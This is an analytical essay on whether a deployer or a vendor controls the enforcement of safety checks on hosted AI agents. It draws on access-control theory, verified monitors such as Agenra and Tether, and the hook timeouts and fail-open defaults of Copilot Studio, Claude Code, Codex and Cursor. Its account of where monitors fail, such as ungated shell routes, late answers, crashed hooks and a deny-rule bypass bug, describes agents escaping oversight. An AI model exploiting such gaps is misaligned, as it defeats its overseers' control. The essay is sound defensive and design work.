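# Who should own the enforcement point when safety controls run on a vendor's agent runtime?

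## What is an enforcement point, and who can own one?

An enforcement point is the part of a computer system that carries out an access rule by allowing or blocking an action. The term comes from access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which data. It now matters to companies that use AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task step by step by reading files, running commands and sending messages. Many of these companies (the *deployers*) run their agents on software built and operated by another company (the *vendor*), which often makes the model too. A deployer can write its own rules for the agent and buy a tool that applies them, but the final step of blocking a forbidden action often happens inside the vendor's software.

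### One forbidden email

A firm might use an agent to handle correspondence with suppliers. The agent runs on the vendor's servers, can read the firm's shared files and can send email. The firm's one rule is that the agent must not send customer files to outside addresses. An employee asks the agent to answer a supplier's question about delivery volumes, and the agent is about to attach the full customer list to its reply. The agent may have made a mistake, or an attacker may have hidden an instruction in the supplier's message, but the email takes the same path in either case.

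The *model* is the neural network that takes in text and produces text. To send an email, it produces a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool ("send email") and supplies its arguments (a recipient, a message and an attachment). The model cannot carry out the request itself, so another program has to. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* sorts tools by where that program runs. The customer's own application runs client tools and sends the results back to the model, while Anthropic's infrastructure runs server tools, such as web search.

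In the firm's case, the program is the vendor's *agent runtime*, or harness, which is the software around the model that runs its loop, holds its context and executes its tool calls. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a product in which Anthropic supplies the harness and the machines, so the customer does not have to build an agent loop or a tool execution layer.

Just before the runtime executes the email call, it reaches a *hook*, a place where the vendor lets outside code inspect an event and sometimes stop it. Hooks have become common in coding agents, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter whose author works for Zenity, a company that sells such controls. In the example, the hook sends the details of the call to a policy service that the firm runs or rents. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for such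 checks, asks vendors to pass on at least the tool's name, the operation, its parameters, the user's identity and a session identifier.

The policy service is the *decision point*, the component that applies the policy and returns a verdict. Here it returns "deny" because the recipient's address is outside the firm and the attachment comes from the customer folder.

The verdict goes back to the vendor's servers as a short message, and code there determines whether it takes effect. That code is the *enforcement point*. If it drops the tool call, the customer list stays where it is and the model receives a notice of refusal, but if it executes the call anyway, the list leaves.

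A runtime may execute a call after a "deny" for several reasons. The vendor may have built the hook to send a notification without waiting for the reply, so the email is sent before the verdict arrives. (Errico's specification rules this out by requiring the hook to return a decision before any tool takes effect.) If the policy service is slow, the runtime may proceed by default after a few seconds. The agent may have a second route to the mail system, such as a shell command, that no hook covers. The runtime may also have a bug, like one that Resilient Cyber describes and the security company Adversa AI disclosed in March 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, skipped its users' deny rules whenever a shell command had more than 50 subcommands, because of a limit meant to keep the interface from freezing. Nobody intended to defeat a rule in that case, and I'd guess that such failures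 are usually unintentional.

In all of these cases the firm's own log reads "deny", just as it does when the email is not sent. *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a proposed contract between organisations and the agent runtimes they use, treats authorisation and execution as separate events because a record that someone invoked a tool does not establish whether anything happened in the outside world. Everyday descriptions of hooks tend to blur the two. Resilient Cyber, for example, writes that if the hook denies the action, "the agent cannot proceed". That is true when the runtime works as documented, but the outside code only returns a value, and the runtime has to stop the action.

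### Why access-control standards separate decision from enforcement

The distinction is much older than AI agents. Its best-known statement is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard from the industry consortium OASIS for writing access policies and exchanging decisions based on them. In its model, an administrator writes a policy and makes it available to the decision point. The enforcement point receives each access request and forwards it to a component that translates it into a standard form and gathers the facts the decision point needs, such as the requester's role. The decision point evaluates the request against the policy and returns its decision, and the enforcement point grants or refuses access.

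The decision point can return "permit", "deny", "not applicable" if it has no policy for the request, or "indeterminate" if it cannot evaluate the request, for example because a fact is missing or the network failed. OASIS defines a deny-biased enforcement point, which refuses the request in the last two cases, and a permit-biased one, which allows it. For the base kind of enforcement point, OASIS leaves the behaviour in those two cases undefined.

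Suppose the firm's policy service cannot determine whether the attachment is a customer file, and returns "indeterminate". The runtime then blocks the email if it is deny-biased and sends it if it is permit-biased. Whether the email is sent therefore depends on the vendor's default, even though the firm wrote the rule and its own service evaluated it.

OASIS separated the decision point from the enforcement point so that a large company would not have to rewrite the same policy for each of its many enforcement points (the standard mentions remote-access gateways, web servers and email programs). According to its 2024 draft of version 4.0, companies configure each point independently, which makes any change of policy expensive and unreliable. So the separation began as a way for one organisation to manage its own equipment. Under the 2017 text, the enforcement point "MUST abide by the authorization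 decision", but the means of establishing trust between the components is out of scope. That gap is tolerable when one company runs both components, but it matters much more when the decision point belongs to the firm and the enforcement point to its supplier.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work more finely in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), its guide to networks in which no request is trusted merely because of where it comes from. A policy engine makes the decision and logs it. A policy administrator carries out the decision by sending commands to the enforcement point, which opens, monitors and closes the connection. The decision log is therefore kept by the policy engine, not the enforcement point.

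NIST compares the enforcement point to an airport security checkpoint. Everyone who has passed through counts as trusted, and the checkpoint cannot apply further policies to them in the terminal. In the same guide, NIST notes that many cloud applications may not allow customers to install their own security components, and suggests that these customers base their policies on the requester's identity. For the firm, that could mean giving the agent a mail account with narrower rights. This is a coarser control, since an account that cannot write to outside addresses cannot answer suppliers either.

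*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) separates voluntary compliance, in which the agent chooses whether to consult the policy engine, from enforced compliance, in which no action can run without passing through the engine. Writing the email rule into the agent's instructions achieves neither. It makes the forbidden email less likely, but nothing stops the agent from proposing it and the runtime from sending it. On a hosted runtime, a well-built hook can enforce the model's compliance, but the vendor's compliance remains voluntary because the vendor wrote the code that consults the policy engine and can rewrite it.

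### Five powers

Ownership of an enforcement point can be split into five powers: writing the rule, deciding each case, carrying out the decision, keeping the record, and changing or withdrawing the mechanism. Two parties who both say they control the agent may both be right, because each may hold different powers.

The firm in the example clearly writes the rule. It also makes the decision, but less completely than it may think, because the hook's builder determines what information the policy service receives. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes governance layers that query a decision point from inside the agent's code, from a web proxy or from a coding agent's hook. One possible failure it lists is that the code at one of these places turns the action into a different question. If the vendor's hook reports the recipient but leaves out the attachment, the firm's service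 decides only whether the agent may email a supplier, and it approves the email without checking the attachment.

According to Errico, when agents run on vendor infrastructure, the customer controls the policy logic and the decisions, and the vendor controls the mechanism that enforces them. Majid would instead have a "host" answerable to the organisation keep the decisions, the enforcement path and the authoritative record, while the runtime only proposes actions. The host may delegate enforcement to a trusted service but remains responsible for it. The host must also withhold every credential and network route that would let the runtime bypass it, which is hard to do on someone else's servers. Majid's proposal is a design that has not yet been implemented or measured.

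The record is easy to overlook until there is a dispute. In Claude Managed Agents, the service keeps the event history, and the customer can fetch all of it or delete sessions. An auditor who arrives six months after the email incident therefore depends on the vendor to have kept a complete history and on the firm not to have deleted it.

A vendor that hosts the harness can also change the enforcement mechanism. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* presents the fact that "the harness evolves alongside the model" as a benefit of the hosted service. It probably does benefit most customers, who would otherwise have to retune their own harness for each new model. But the enforcement point is part of the harness, so an update that improves the agent can also change which events reach the hook, and a vendor can discontinue a hook altogether.

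### Three hosting arrangements

Who holds each power depends largely on whose code runs on whose machines. In the vendor-hosted arrangement, both belong to the vendor. Errico's examples are ChatGPT, Claude.ai and Microsoft Copilot, where the customer has no access to the network paths, the runtime code or the computers. In the second arrangement, the vendor's software runs on the deployer's machines, as a coding agent does on a developer's laptop. Anthropic also offers companies a version of its coding environments in which they build and maintain the machine image, operate the fleet and control its network, although the content of each session still goes to Anthropic. In the third arrangement, the deployer writes or assembles its own runtime and calls the model only for its output.

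| Power | Vendor-hosted | Vendor's software on deployer's machines | Deployer runs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Deployer, within what the vendor supports | Deployer, within what the software supports | Deployer |
| Making the decision | Deployer, if there is a hook; otherwise vendor | Deployer, through a hook or its own controls | Deployer |
| Carrying it out | Vendor | Vendor's code, with the deployer's network and operating system as a second barrier | Deployer |
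| Keeping the record | Vendor; deployer logs its own verdicts | Both | Deployer |
| Changing or withdrawing the mechanism | Vendor | Vendor writes new versions; deployer may control when to install them | Deployer |

Real products do not always fit one column. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's commands run. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes self-hosted sandboxes, which keep the agent loop on Anthropic's infrastructure but move tool execution to the customer's. The customer runs a program called a worker. When Claude requests a tool call, the worker runs it locally and posts the result back, according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*. If the firm serves its email tool from the worker, it can refuse the forbidden email there, whatever the vendor's runtime does.

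But the worker covers only the calls that reach it. The email tool might instead sit on a public server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's side can then contact that server directly, without going through the firm's worker.

The last column also needs a qualification. A deployer with its own runtime may still switch on server tools, and Anthropic says the model can then search the web or execute code several times within one request, "all without your application participating". The deployer owns the enforcement point for its own email tool but not for those searches. Ownership can therefore differ between the routes by which a single agent acts.

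### Whose verdict, and what is it worth?

Besides the vendor and the deployer, three other parties have a stake in the forbidden email. An independent tool maker may supply the policy service. Zenity, for instance, sells a product that works inside the execution path of agents on Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, so it depends partly on Microsoft to keep its promise to block unsafe actions. An auditor must later judge whether the rule held all year, mostly from records that others kept. A regulator may never see the individual email but must decide which company is responsible for it. *Overseer* means any party other than the vendor that must limit, monitor or judge the agent, including the deployer.

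Errico calls the customer's reliance on the vendor's hook "a significant trust assumption", and says it does not arise where the organisation controls the network, the agent's code or the host computer. That seems to overstate the independence of deployers in the middle column of the table. A deployer that owns the laptop but not the agent's code can block a network address by itself, but it still relies on the vendor's code to block one attachment while allowing another.

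Under long-standing criteria in computer security, a checkpoint can be relied on only if it is always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify. An overseer can hold its own policy service to these criteria, but it usually cannot inspect the vendor's runtime in the same way, and the runtime determines whether a "deny" verdict stops the email. This leaves open how much an overseer can rely on a verdict that another party carries out.

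## What makes a checkpoint trustworthy?

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including many who had to write and run their own programs. Locks and passwords keep strangers out, but they don't stop a spy who has a valid account. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) therefore placed the defence inside the machine, at the point where it runs each user's program. Its criteria are still the usual test of a checkpoint. An AI agent resembles the untrusted user quite closely. It has a valid account and can often run its own code, and an instruction hidden in a supplier's message can make it act against the firm it works for.

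### Three requirements and one failure

Anderson's defence is the *reference monitor*, which checks every access that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program. The monitor checks each access against a table of the kinds of access (such as "read" or "write") that each user or program is allowed to each file or device. Anderson sets three requirements for the hardware and software that implement the monitor. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because a check that someone can alter protects nothing. The system must invoke it on every access, because any program that escapes the check has to be as trustworthy as the check itself. And it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". The security of the whole system depends on this mechanism, so no one can justify certifying the system without establishing that the mechanism works correctly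 in every case.

Break-in tests are a poor way to show that a checkpoint is trustworthy. By 1972, every known team of hired attackers had broken into its target. Anderson points out that a failed attempt would have proved little, because the system's security would still have been unknown.

The report's worked example is GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, so the hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write a file, a program had to call the GCOS III supervisor, which acted on the user's behalf. Most of the supervisor ran with the hardware's memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. If we count the supervisor as the monitor instead, the monitor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely.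 The system was also open to tampering, as several teams had already shown by breaking in.

An agent runtime poses the same dilemma. If the hook is the monitor, any runtime code that acts without going through it breaks the rule that the check always runs, as with the Claude Code bug that skipped deny rules for very long commands. If the whole runtime is the monitor, it is probably too large for anyone to analyse completely.

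Anderson thought that a Honeywell machine could run a reasonably secure query system if the system checked every request to the database and users could only ask for records, not write programs. An agent with one email tool and one search tool resembles those users, but an agent with a command shell can write programs, so it needs a much stronger checkpoint.

### Actions that no hook covers

If a system suspends the check for some programs, Anderson counts those programs as part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Security engineers now call this apparatus the *trusted computing base*, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Exempting a program therefore adds it to the trusted computing base, even if no one documents the addition.

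Suppose the firm's agent has a shell as well as an email tool, and the vendor's hook covers only the email tool. The agent can write a short script that mails the customer list. The shell and the mail program now belong to the trusted computing base, and so does the model, because nothing checks the commands it chooses before they take effect. But the model is what the firm set out to guard against. Anyone who can put text in front of it can try to tamper with it, and nobody knows how to analyse a large neural network completely. The firm's two sound options are to remove the shell's route to the mail system or to put a check on that route, for example in the operating system.

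Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gave the requirement its modern name, *complete mediation*, which means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. The requirement also covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder call for a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and they are sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An agent runtime may resume a session after a crash and repeat its last tool call, or a user may click "always allow" in the morning and the firm may withdraw that permission at noon. If the runtime still relies on the morning's approval, it sends the afternoon's emails without a valid check, even though the hook fired once.

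Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why a checkpoint should be small. Ordinary users do not try forbidden things, so a mistake that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, and somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line. For a similar reason, they prefer rules that list what is allowed. If the firm leaves a supplier off its list of allowed addresses, an email fails and an employee complains, whereas if it leaves an address off a list of forbidden ones, the email goes out and probably nobody notices.

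### Software from outside the Air Force

Anderson reports that the Air Force bought its operating systems from manufacturers, and that its lack of control over their development contributed "strongly" to the reluctance to certify them. In nearly all systems of the time, the manufacturer also maintained and improved the software, so the Air Force had no way to rule out that someone had inserted a *trap door*, a hidden means of switching off the controls.

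Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, notes that even if people with full clearance develop an application, the software underneath may contain a trap door. An independent policy service that relies on a vendor's hook faces the same risk from the runtime. Anderson's first volume also criticises computer networks in which one machine accepted another's messages as valid on the "questionable" assumption that the other machine was secure. A policy service relies on the same assumption when it accepts the vendor's description of a tool call.

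The proposed remedy was to gather the security functions into one or a few program modules and have fully cleared people write them in a secure environment. This requires control over production, at least for a small part of the system. For compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, Anderson accepts as an alternative that someone either certifies the compiler to be free of trap doors or checks its output independently. So the Air Force did not need to make everything it relied on.

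Anderson was worried about enemy agents. A vendor of agent software is much more likely to disable a hook by accident in a routine update than to plant a trap door. But the point about maintenance also applies to accidents, because an overseer that inspected last month's version knows little about the current one.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Even a perfect checkpoint could not enforce some rules. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and halts it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor observes only the current run, so the rule must be one that each run satisfies or violates by itself. The monitor cannot observe future steps, so it must stop a run that is in violation now, even if later steps would have corrected the violation, because the program might end before taking them.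 It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, which informally require that "nothing bad" ever happens. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs, σ any run, σ[..i] its first i steps, and τ any possible continuation. Γ is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

A rule is a safety property if every unacceptable run has a step after which no continuation can make the run acceptable. Schneider proves that no monitor of this kind can enforce a rule that is not a safety property.

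Schneider's example of an enforceable rule forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every send in the second. The firm could similarly bar the agent from emailing outside addresses once it has opened the customer folder. A violation would occur at a definite step, the first such email, and the monitor can block it.

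A monitor cannot enforce, by halting the agent, a rule that every question from a supplier must eventually get an answer. However long the agent has been silent, it could still reply, so no finite record proves a violation. Halting the agent would only make an answer less likely. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce, in which a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but cannot guarantee the delivery.

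A rule that an email must reveal nothing about the customer list is unenforceable for a different reason. Whether the email reveals something depends on what the agent would have written if the list had been different, and the monitor sees only one run. In practice, designers enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on outside email after the agent opens the folder, and accept that it also blocks harmless replies. A stricter rule always exists, since a monitor that blocks every action satisfies any enforceable policy, but stricter rules make the agent less useful.

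The theorem describes what no monitor can do. For a monitor to enforce even a safety property, Schneider adds two assumptions: the monitor must be able to stop the program, and the program must not be able to corrupt the monitor or its inputs. Hooks are weakest at their inputs. Schneider separates the part that notices and forwards a step from the part that judges it, much as a hook differs from a policy service. A designer may save time by filtering out steps that seem irrelevant, but then anyone who corrupts the filter can defeat the monitor. The rule-writer must also have found every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". On a hosted runtime, the vendor writes the filter, and only the vendor is likely to know every way a message can be sent.

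A monitor may also have only partial control over the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The passage of time is the standard example of an action it can only observe. "Answer every supplier within a day" is a safety property, because a missed deadline shows in a finite record, but a monitor cannot prevent the deadline from passing. In the paper's refined sense, a rule is enforceable only if every violation is completed by an action that the monitor can prevent.

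An overseer with incomplete hooks can still enforce some rules. Suppose the vendor merely notifies the firm when the agent opens a file, but waits for the firm's permission before letting the agent send an email. The firm can enforce "no outside email after opening the customer folder", because the forbidden step is the email. If the vendor instead waits for permission before the agent opens a file and merely notifies the firm of emails, the firm can only record the violation or forbid the agent to open the folder at all.

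Basin and colleagues also describe a variant in which the system asks the monitor for permission and then "proceeds according to" the answer. They compare it to the decision point in XACML, the OASIS standard. The vendor's hook works this way. The mathematics applies to the hook only if we assume that the runtime obeys the answer, and whether it does is what the firm wanted to establish.

### Holding an action back

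Besides refusing a program's actions, a monitor can suppress them or insert actions on the program's behalf. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study such monitors, called *edit automata*, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). The main technique resembles a database transaction. The monitor appears to accept each action but keeps it in a buffer, and releases the buffer once the sequence as a whole is valid.

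Such a monitor can enforce the rule that an agent that does anything must eventually file an audit record. This is not a safety property, since a run without a record could always acquire one later. The edit automaton holds the agent's emails in an outbox until the agent files the record, and if it never does, no email leaves. In general these monitors can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, in which an endless run is valid exactly when it passes through valid states infinitely often:

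σ is valid ⇔ σ has infinitely many valid prefixes

A computer must also be able to determine whether a finite run is valid, and doing nothing must count as valid. Every safety property is a renewal property, so the monitor can still enforce all of them, but it cannot enforce some other rules. If an agent handles several customer complaints at once and must eventually close each of them, a valid run may always have at least one complaint open. The monitor then never reaches a point where the run so far is valid and it can release its buffer.

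The more serious limits are practical, and Ligatti and colleagues illustrate them with email. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then undo the sending, because the reply comes from someone outside its control. It also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not hold. An overseer that must do more than refuse actions therefore needs a buffer to hold them, and sometimes the credentials as well. A hook that accepts only "allow" or "deny" provides neither, though refusal is enough for many safety properties.

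### Small cores with machine-checked proofs

Anderson's demand for a mechanism small enough to verify was hard to meet in 1972. Two systems from 2026 come closer to meeting it because their policy engines are written in Lean, a programming language that also lets a computer check mathematical proofs about a program.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) tests its checkpoint on a task much like the supplier email. The agent may send the public part of a private report only to Alice, and only once. Before a call reaches the mail tool, the Lean core checks that the text came from the step that removes private fields, that the recipient is the address a designated directory returned, and that the agent has not already used its one attempt. The core counts the attempt before the tool runs, so a failed send also uses it up.

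Shivakumar and colleagues' main result concerns changes to a policy. Widening a permission can block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. For example, an agent may have permission to delete file B once and another to delete file A once, which the system checks in that order. If the first permission is widened to cover either file and the agent deletes A first, it uses up that permission. It can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time. On 51 policy changes that the researchers wrote themselves, their checker certified all 21 that preserved every legitimate workflow and none of the 30 that did not. A certified change can still be unsafe, since raising the limit on sends from one to two preserves every workflow but also permits a second approved email. The certificates also cover only changes to the policy, not a vendor's updates to the software around it.

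In trials with live models, fixed attacks induced Qwen to send the raw report in 15 of 20 unguarded runs. It never did so with Agenra in place, but a simple hand-written guard did just as well. The policy in those trials lacked the rule about where the text came from. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed the calls, the verified core admitted five that the hand-written guard refused, and it rejected them once they had added the rule. Proving that the engine applies its policy correctly does not protect against calls that only a missing rule would block.

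*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case of an agent with a shell. Tether runs each command on a temporary copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds its network traffic at a proxy. It uses these records to infer what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file, and the Lean engine compares that with the policy. Tether then makes the changes permanent or discards them, which implements the buffering of an edit automaton. It also tracks where data came from. If the agent copies a sensitive file into a harmless report and then tries to upload the report, Tether blocks the upload, although it allowed the same command before the copy.

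On two collections of recorded coding-agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and raised false alarms on 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews proposed actions, caught 91.6% of the same attacks with 9.7% false alarms under its default rules, and 89.2% with 3.5% false alarms when given Tether's policy as text. The comparison somewhat favours Tether because the attacks in scope are those whose actions it can trace and model, and because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy against benchmark runs. They also estimate that monitors of this type cannot catch 28.2% of runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other, because doing so requires judging content, such as malicious code that the agent put into a file it was allowed to edit.

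Both teams are explicit about what they still trust, and the lists are long:

| | Agenra | Tether |
|---|---|---|
| What the proofs cover | Selected functions of the core that checks each call, and the certificates for policy changes | The policy engine, and seven guarantees of the test policy |
| What users must still trust | The Python code that translates policies and runs tools; the descriptions of what each tool does; the Lean compiler and runtime | The operating-system kernel; the tracing layer, file overlay and network proxy; the inference from system requests to actions; the Lean proof checker, compiler and runtime |

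Tether's kernel alone is far larger than GCOS III, which Anderson found too big to analyse. The inference step has no proof either. Sistla and colleagues tested it with randomly generated workflows and with an attacking agent, whose success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they closed gaps. These results are useful, but Anderson thought this sort of evidence could never certify a system. The proofs make the policy engine an unlikely source of failure, so reviewers can concentrate on the code around it.

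For hooks, Agenra assumes that when an agent framework consults the core through a callback, the framework will pass on any refusal so that the tool does not run. Shivakumar and colleagues note that a framework that logs the refusal but runs the tool anyway defeats the check. The best-verified decision point available therefore depends on unverified code at the enforcement point.

### Does the overseer have to own the monitor?

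Anderson's requirements and Schneider's assumptions concern how a monitor relates to its target. The monitor must see every relevant step, be able to stop it, be safe from interference, and be open to verification. As it stands, this theory does not show that an overseer can rely only on a monitor it owns. A vendor could in principle build a checkpoint that has all these properties with respect to the model, and may even be better placed to do so, since it runs the agent's loop and can see calls that never reach the customer.

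The theory supports ownership by the overseer only if the vendor's runtime is part of the target. If the firm fears only that the model will misbehave, the runtime is outside the target and can guard against the model. But if the firm also fears that the runtime will skip the check because of a bug, an update or a commercial decision, a check inside the runtime is not isolated from what it should restrain. How much to fear this depends on the overseer. A deployer that already stores its customer list with the vendor trusts it a good deal, while a regulator whose task is to judge the vendor cannot assume that trust.

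One also has to assume that the overseer has no other way to verify the vendor's checkpoint. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend open designs partly so that "any skeptical user" can examine a system before relying on it, and Anderson's treatment of compilers allows independent checks of the output instead. Signed hardware evidence of which software is running may be another way to verify it. Customers of a hosted runtime can rarely do any of this today, but future products could allow it. A shared checkpoint does have to satisfy every user who depends on it, which is harder than satisfying one. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed this problem in shared operating systems and preferred components that each user could replace.

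Verification must also hold after the vendor's next update. An overseer that could examine or refuse each new version before it took effect would not need to own the enforcement point to ensure this.

Finally, ownership has to supply what was missing, which owning the policy service alone does not do. A firm that writes its own runtime gains control over the email and the ability to verify the runtime, but if the runtime is large and nobody analyses it, the firm has the same problem as with GCOS III.

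The inference also assumes that there can be only one monitor. Schneider shows that several monitors acting on the same program enforce all of their policies together, because each can only add refusals. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys. If separate organisations hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The vendor could therefore keep its check while the firm runs another at a point that the email must also pass, such as the firm's own mail server. Neither would have to trust the other to enforce its rule for it, although either could then stop legitimate work. So the theory gives an overseer that distrusts the vendor a reason to own a monitor with real control over the action, but that monitor need not be the vendor's.

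## What can an outside tool see and stop through a vendor's hook?

An overseer with no monitor of its own on the email's path has to work through the vendor's hook. What it can do there varies by product and depends on easily missed details, such as what the runtime does when the overseer's answer comes late.

### How Copilot Studio consults an outside service

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's hosted service for building and running company agents. A customer can connect its agents to an outside threat detection service, which may be the customer's own, Microsoft Defender or another security firm's product. According to Microsoft, before each tool call the agent sends the details to this service, which replies "allow" or "block". If the call is blocked, the agent stops processing and notifies the user; otherwise it continues without the user noticing the check.

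The request to the service contains the user's message, the recent chat history, the outputs of earlier tools, the identities of the agent and the user, the definition of the proposed tool and the values the agent wants to pass to it. It can also include the agent's explanation of why it chose the tool. In Microsoft's example for developers, a user asks the agent to email a customer called John Doe, whose address an earlier tool has looked up. The agent then proposes a message to that address with a blind copy to a stranger. The service returns a block and gives the blind-copy address as the reason. It could not have detected this problem from the tool's name alone.

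That is probably enough for our firm to enforce a rule about recipients, but whether it is enough for attachments depends on the mail tool. If the tool takes a link to a file, the service receives the link and has to find out separately what the file contains. Several useful fields are also optional in the interface, including the chat history, the earlier tool outputs and the user's identity, so a service can't treat a missing field as a sign of trouble. Sending more context also exposes more data to the outside provider, which Microsoft warns may process and store it outside the customer's region, under the provider's own policies.

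The check applies only to agents with generative orchestration, in which a language model chooses the tools. Copilot Studio skips it for "classic" agents, whose builders script the conversation in advance. This is partly reasonable because a scripted agent has less room to act unexpectedly, but a bad script can still send data to the wrong place. If a firm runs both kinds, its service's log will include only the generative agents.

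The service has one second to answer. If it takes longer, Microsoft tells developers, the agent behaves as if the response had been "allow". This is still the default, but administrators can now change it. Microsoft's instructions for administrators as of February 2026, then still labelled a preview, describe a setting for errors and late answers that can be changed from "Allow the agent to respond" to "Block the query". The same instructions also state, without qualification, that the agent proceeds after one second, and the developer guidance of June 2026 describes only that behaviour. Both passages probably describe the default. The request doesn't include the setting, so a security firm that answers late can't tell from the request whether the customer's agent went ahead.

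### What late answers add up to

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the checks arrive late, independently of one another, and that a task takes *n* tool calls. With the default setting, the chance that at least one call goes unchecked is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the service is late on 1% of calls and a task makes 200 calls, the chance that at least one call runs without a check is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. On average, two calls per task run without a check. For the chance to fall to 1%, the service could be late on only about one in 20,000 calls.

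The 87% matters most to an auditor who wants to confirm that the service checked every action. The firm's own risk is much smaller. If the agent attempts one forbidden email among its 200 calls, that email has a 1% chance of going unchecked. If it makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one goes unchecked rises to almost 10%. Copilot Studio limits this risk by stopping the agent at the first block, but coding agents usually pass the refusal back to the model, which can then try something else.

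Late answers are probably not independent, because services tend to fail in outages. If the service is down 1% of the time, the average number of unchecked calls is the same as if each answer had an independent 1% chance of being late. But if tasks are short compared with an outage, roughly 1% of tasks lose all their checks and the rest lose none.

By the same arithmetic, the stricter "Block the query" setting would cause at least one refusal unrelated to the policy in about 87% of 200-call tasks if 1% of answers were late. Even if only one answer in 2,000 were late, nearly one in ten of these tasks would hit such a refusal. A vendor has a reason to ship the permissive default, because its customers notice when an agent keeps stopping but not when a check is missed.

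### Coding agents wait longer, but most let failures through

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor all let a deployer attach programs to events in the agent's loop. Typically the runtime starts the program, gives it a description of the event and reads its response. The program may in turn query an outside policy service. The table below compares these three products with Copilot Studio, using Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, OpenAI's *Hooks* from May 2026 and Cursor's *Hooks* from September 2026. Its last row uses OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* and *Guardrails* to cover the Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for companies that build their own agents.

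| Product | What a check can stop | Context it receives | Does the runtime wait? | On timeout or error | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Tool calls of generative agents, not of classic ones | User's message, recent chat, earlier tool outputs, agent's reasoning, tool and arguments, identities | Yes, for one second | Proceeds by default; an administrator can choose to block | Customer's administrator |
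| Claude Code | Prompts and almost all tool calls | Tool and arguments, working directory, which subagent is acting, origin of an MCP server | Yes, for 600 seconds by default on most events, unless the hook runs in the background | Continues to the normal permission rules by default; the deployer can choose to block | Users for their own hooks; only administrators for managed ones |
| Codex | Prompts, simple shell commands, file edits and MCP calls, but not web searches or every shell command | Tool and arguments, model, working directory, permission mode, path to the transcript | Yes, for 600 seconds by default | Proceeds | Users for their own hooks; only administrators for managed ones |
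| Cursor | Prompts and all types of tool, except in the first read-only turns of some cloud agents | Tool and arguments, model, agent's message, user's email address, Cursor's version, path to the transcript | Yes, up to a time limit | Proceeds by default; the deployer can choose to block | Whoever controls the configuration: user, project or administrator |
| Agents SDK | Calls to tools that the deployer defines, but not to hosted or built-in ones | User's input, agent's output, or a tool call and its arguments | Yes for tool checks; by default no for checks on the user's input | Depends on the deployer's code | Deployer |

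Claude Code and Codex have a limit of ten minutes, so late answers are a much smaller problem for them than for Copilot Studio, and broken hooks are the bigger worry. In Claude Code, a hook program blocks an action by ending with exit code 2. Exit code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, lets the action through. Anthropic warns that a policy hook with a mistyped path or a crashing script therefore "lets everything through". The user may see an error notice, but the company's security team may not hear of it. Since Claude Code version 2.1.295, a deployer can set command and web hooks so that any failure blocks the action, and Cursor has a similar option. OpenAI describes no such option for Codex, and according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks* (2026), a guide on a website about the product, Codex proceeds when a hook crashes, times out or returns invalid output.

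When a hook fails in Claude Code, the call still goes through the normal permission rules, which may block it or prompt the user for approval. But the vendor's code then makes the decision as well as carrying it out.

Even when a hook runs successfully, products can handle its answer differently. If the firm's hook returns "ask", meaning that a person should approve the call, Claude Code normally shows the user a permission prompt. As of May 2026, Codex did not support "ask", so it marked the hook as failed and continued the tool call. Cursor accepts "ask" from its general tool hook but does not enforce it. A deployer that reuses one policy script across all three products could therefore get human review only in Claude Code.

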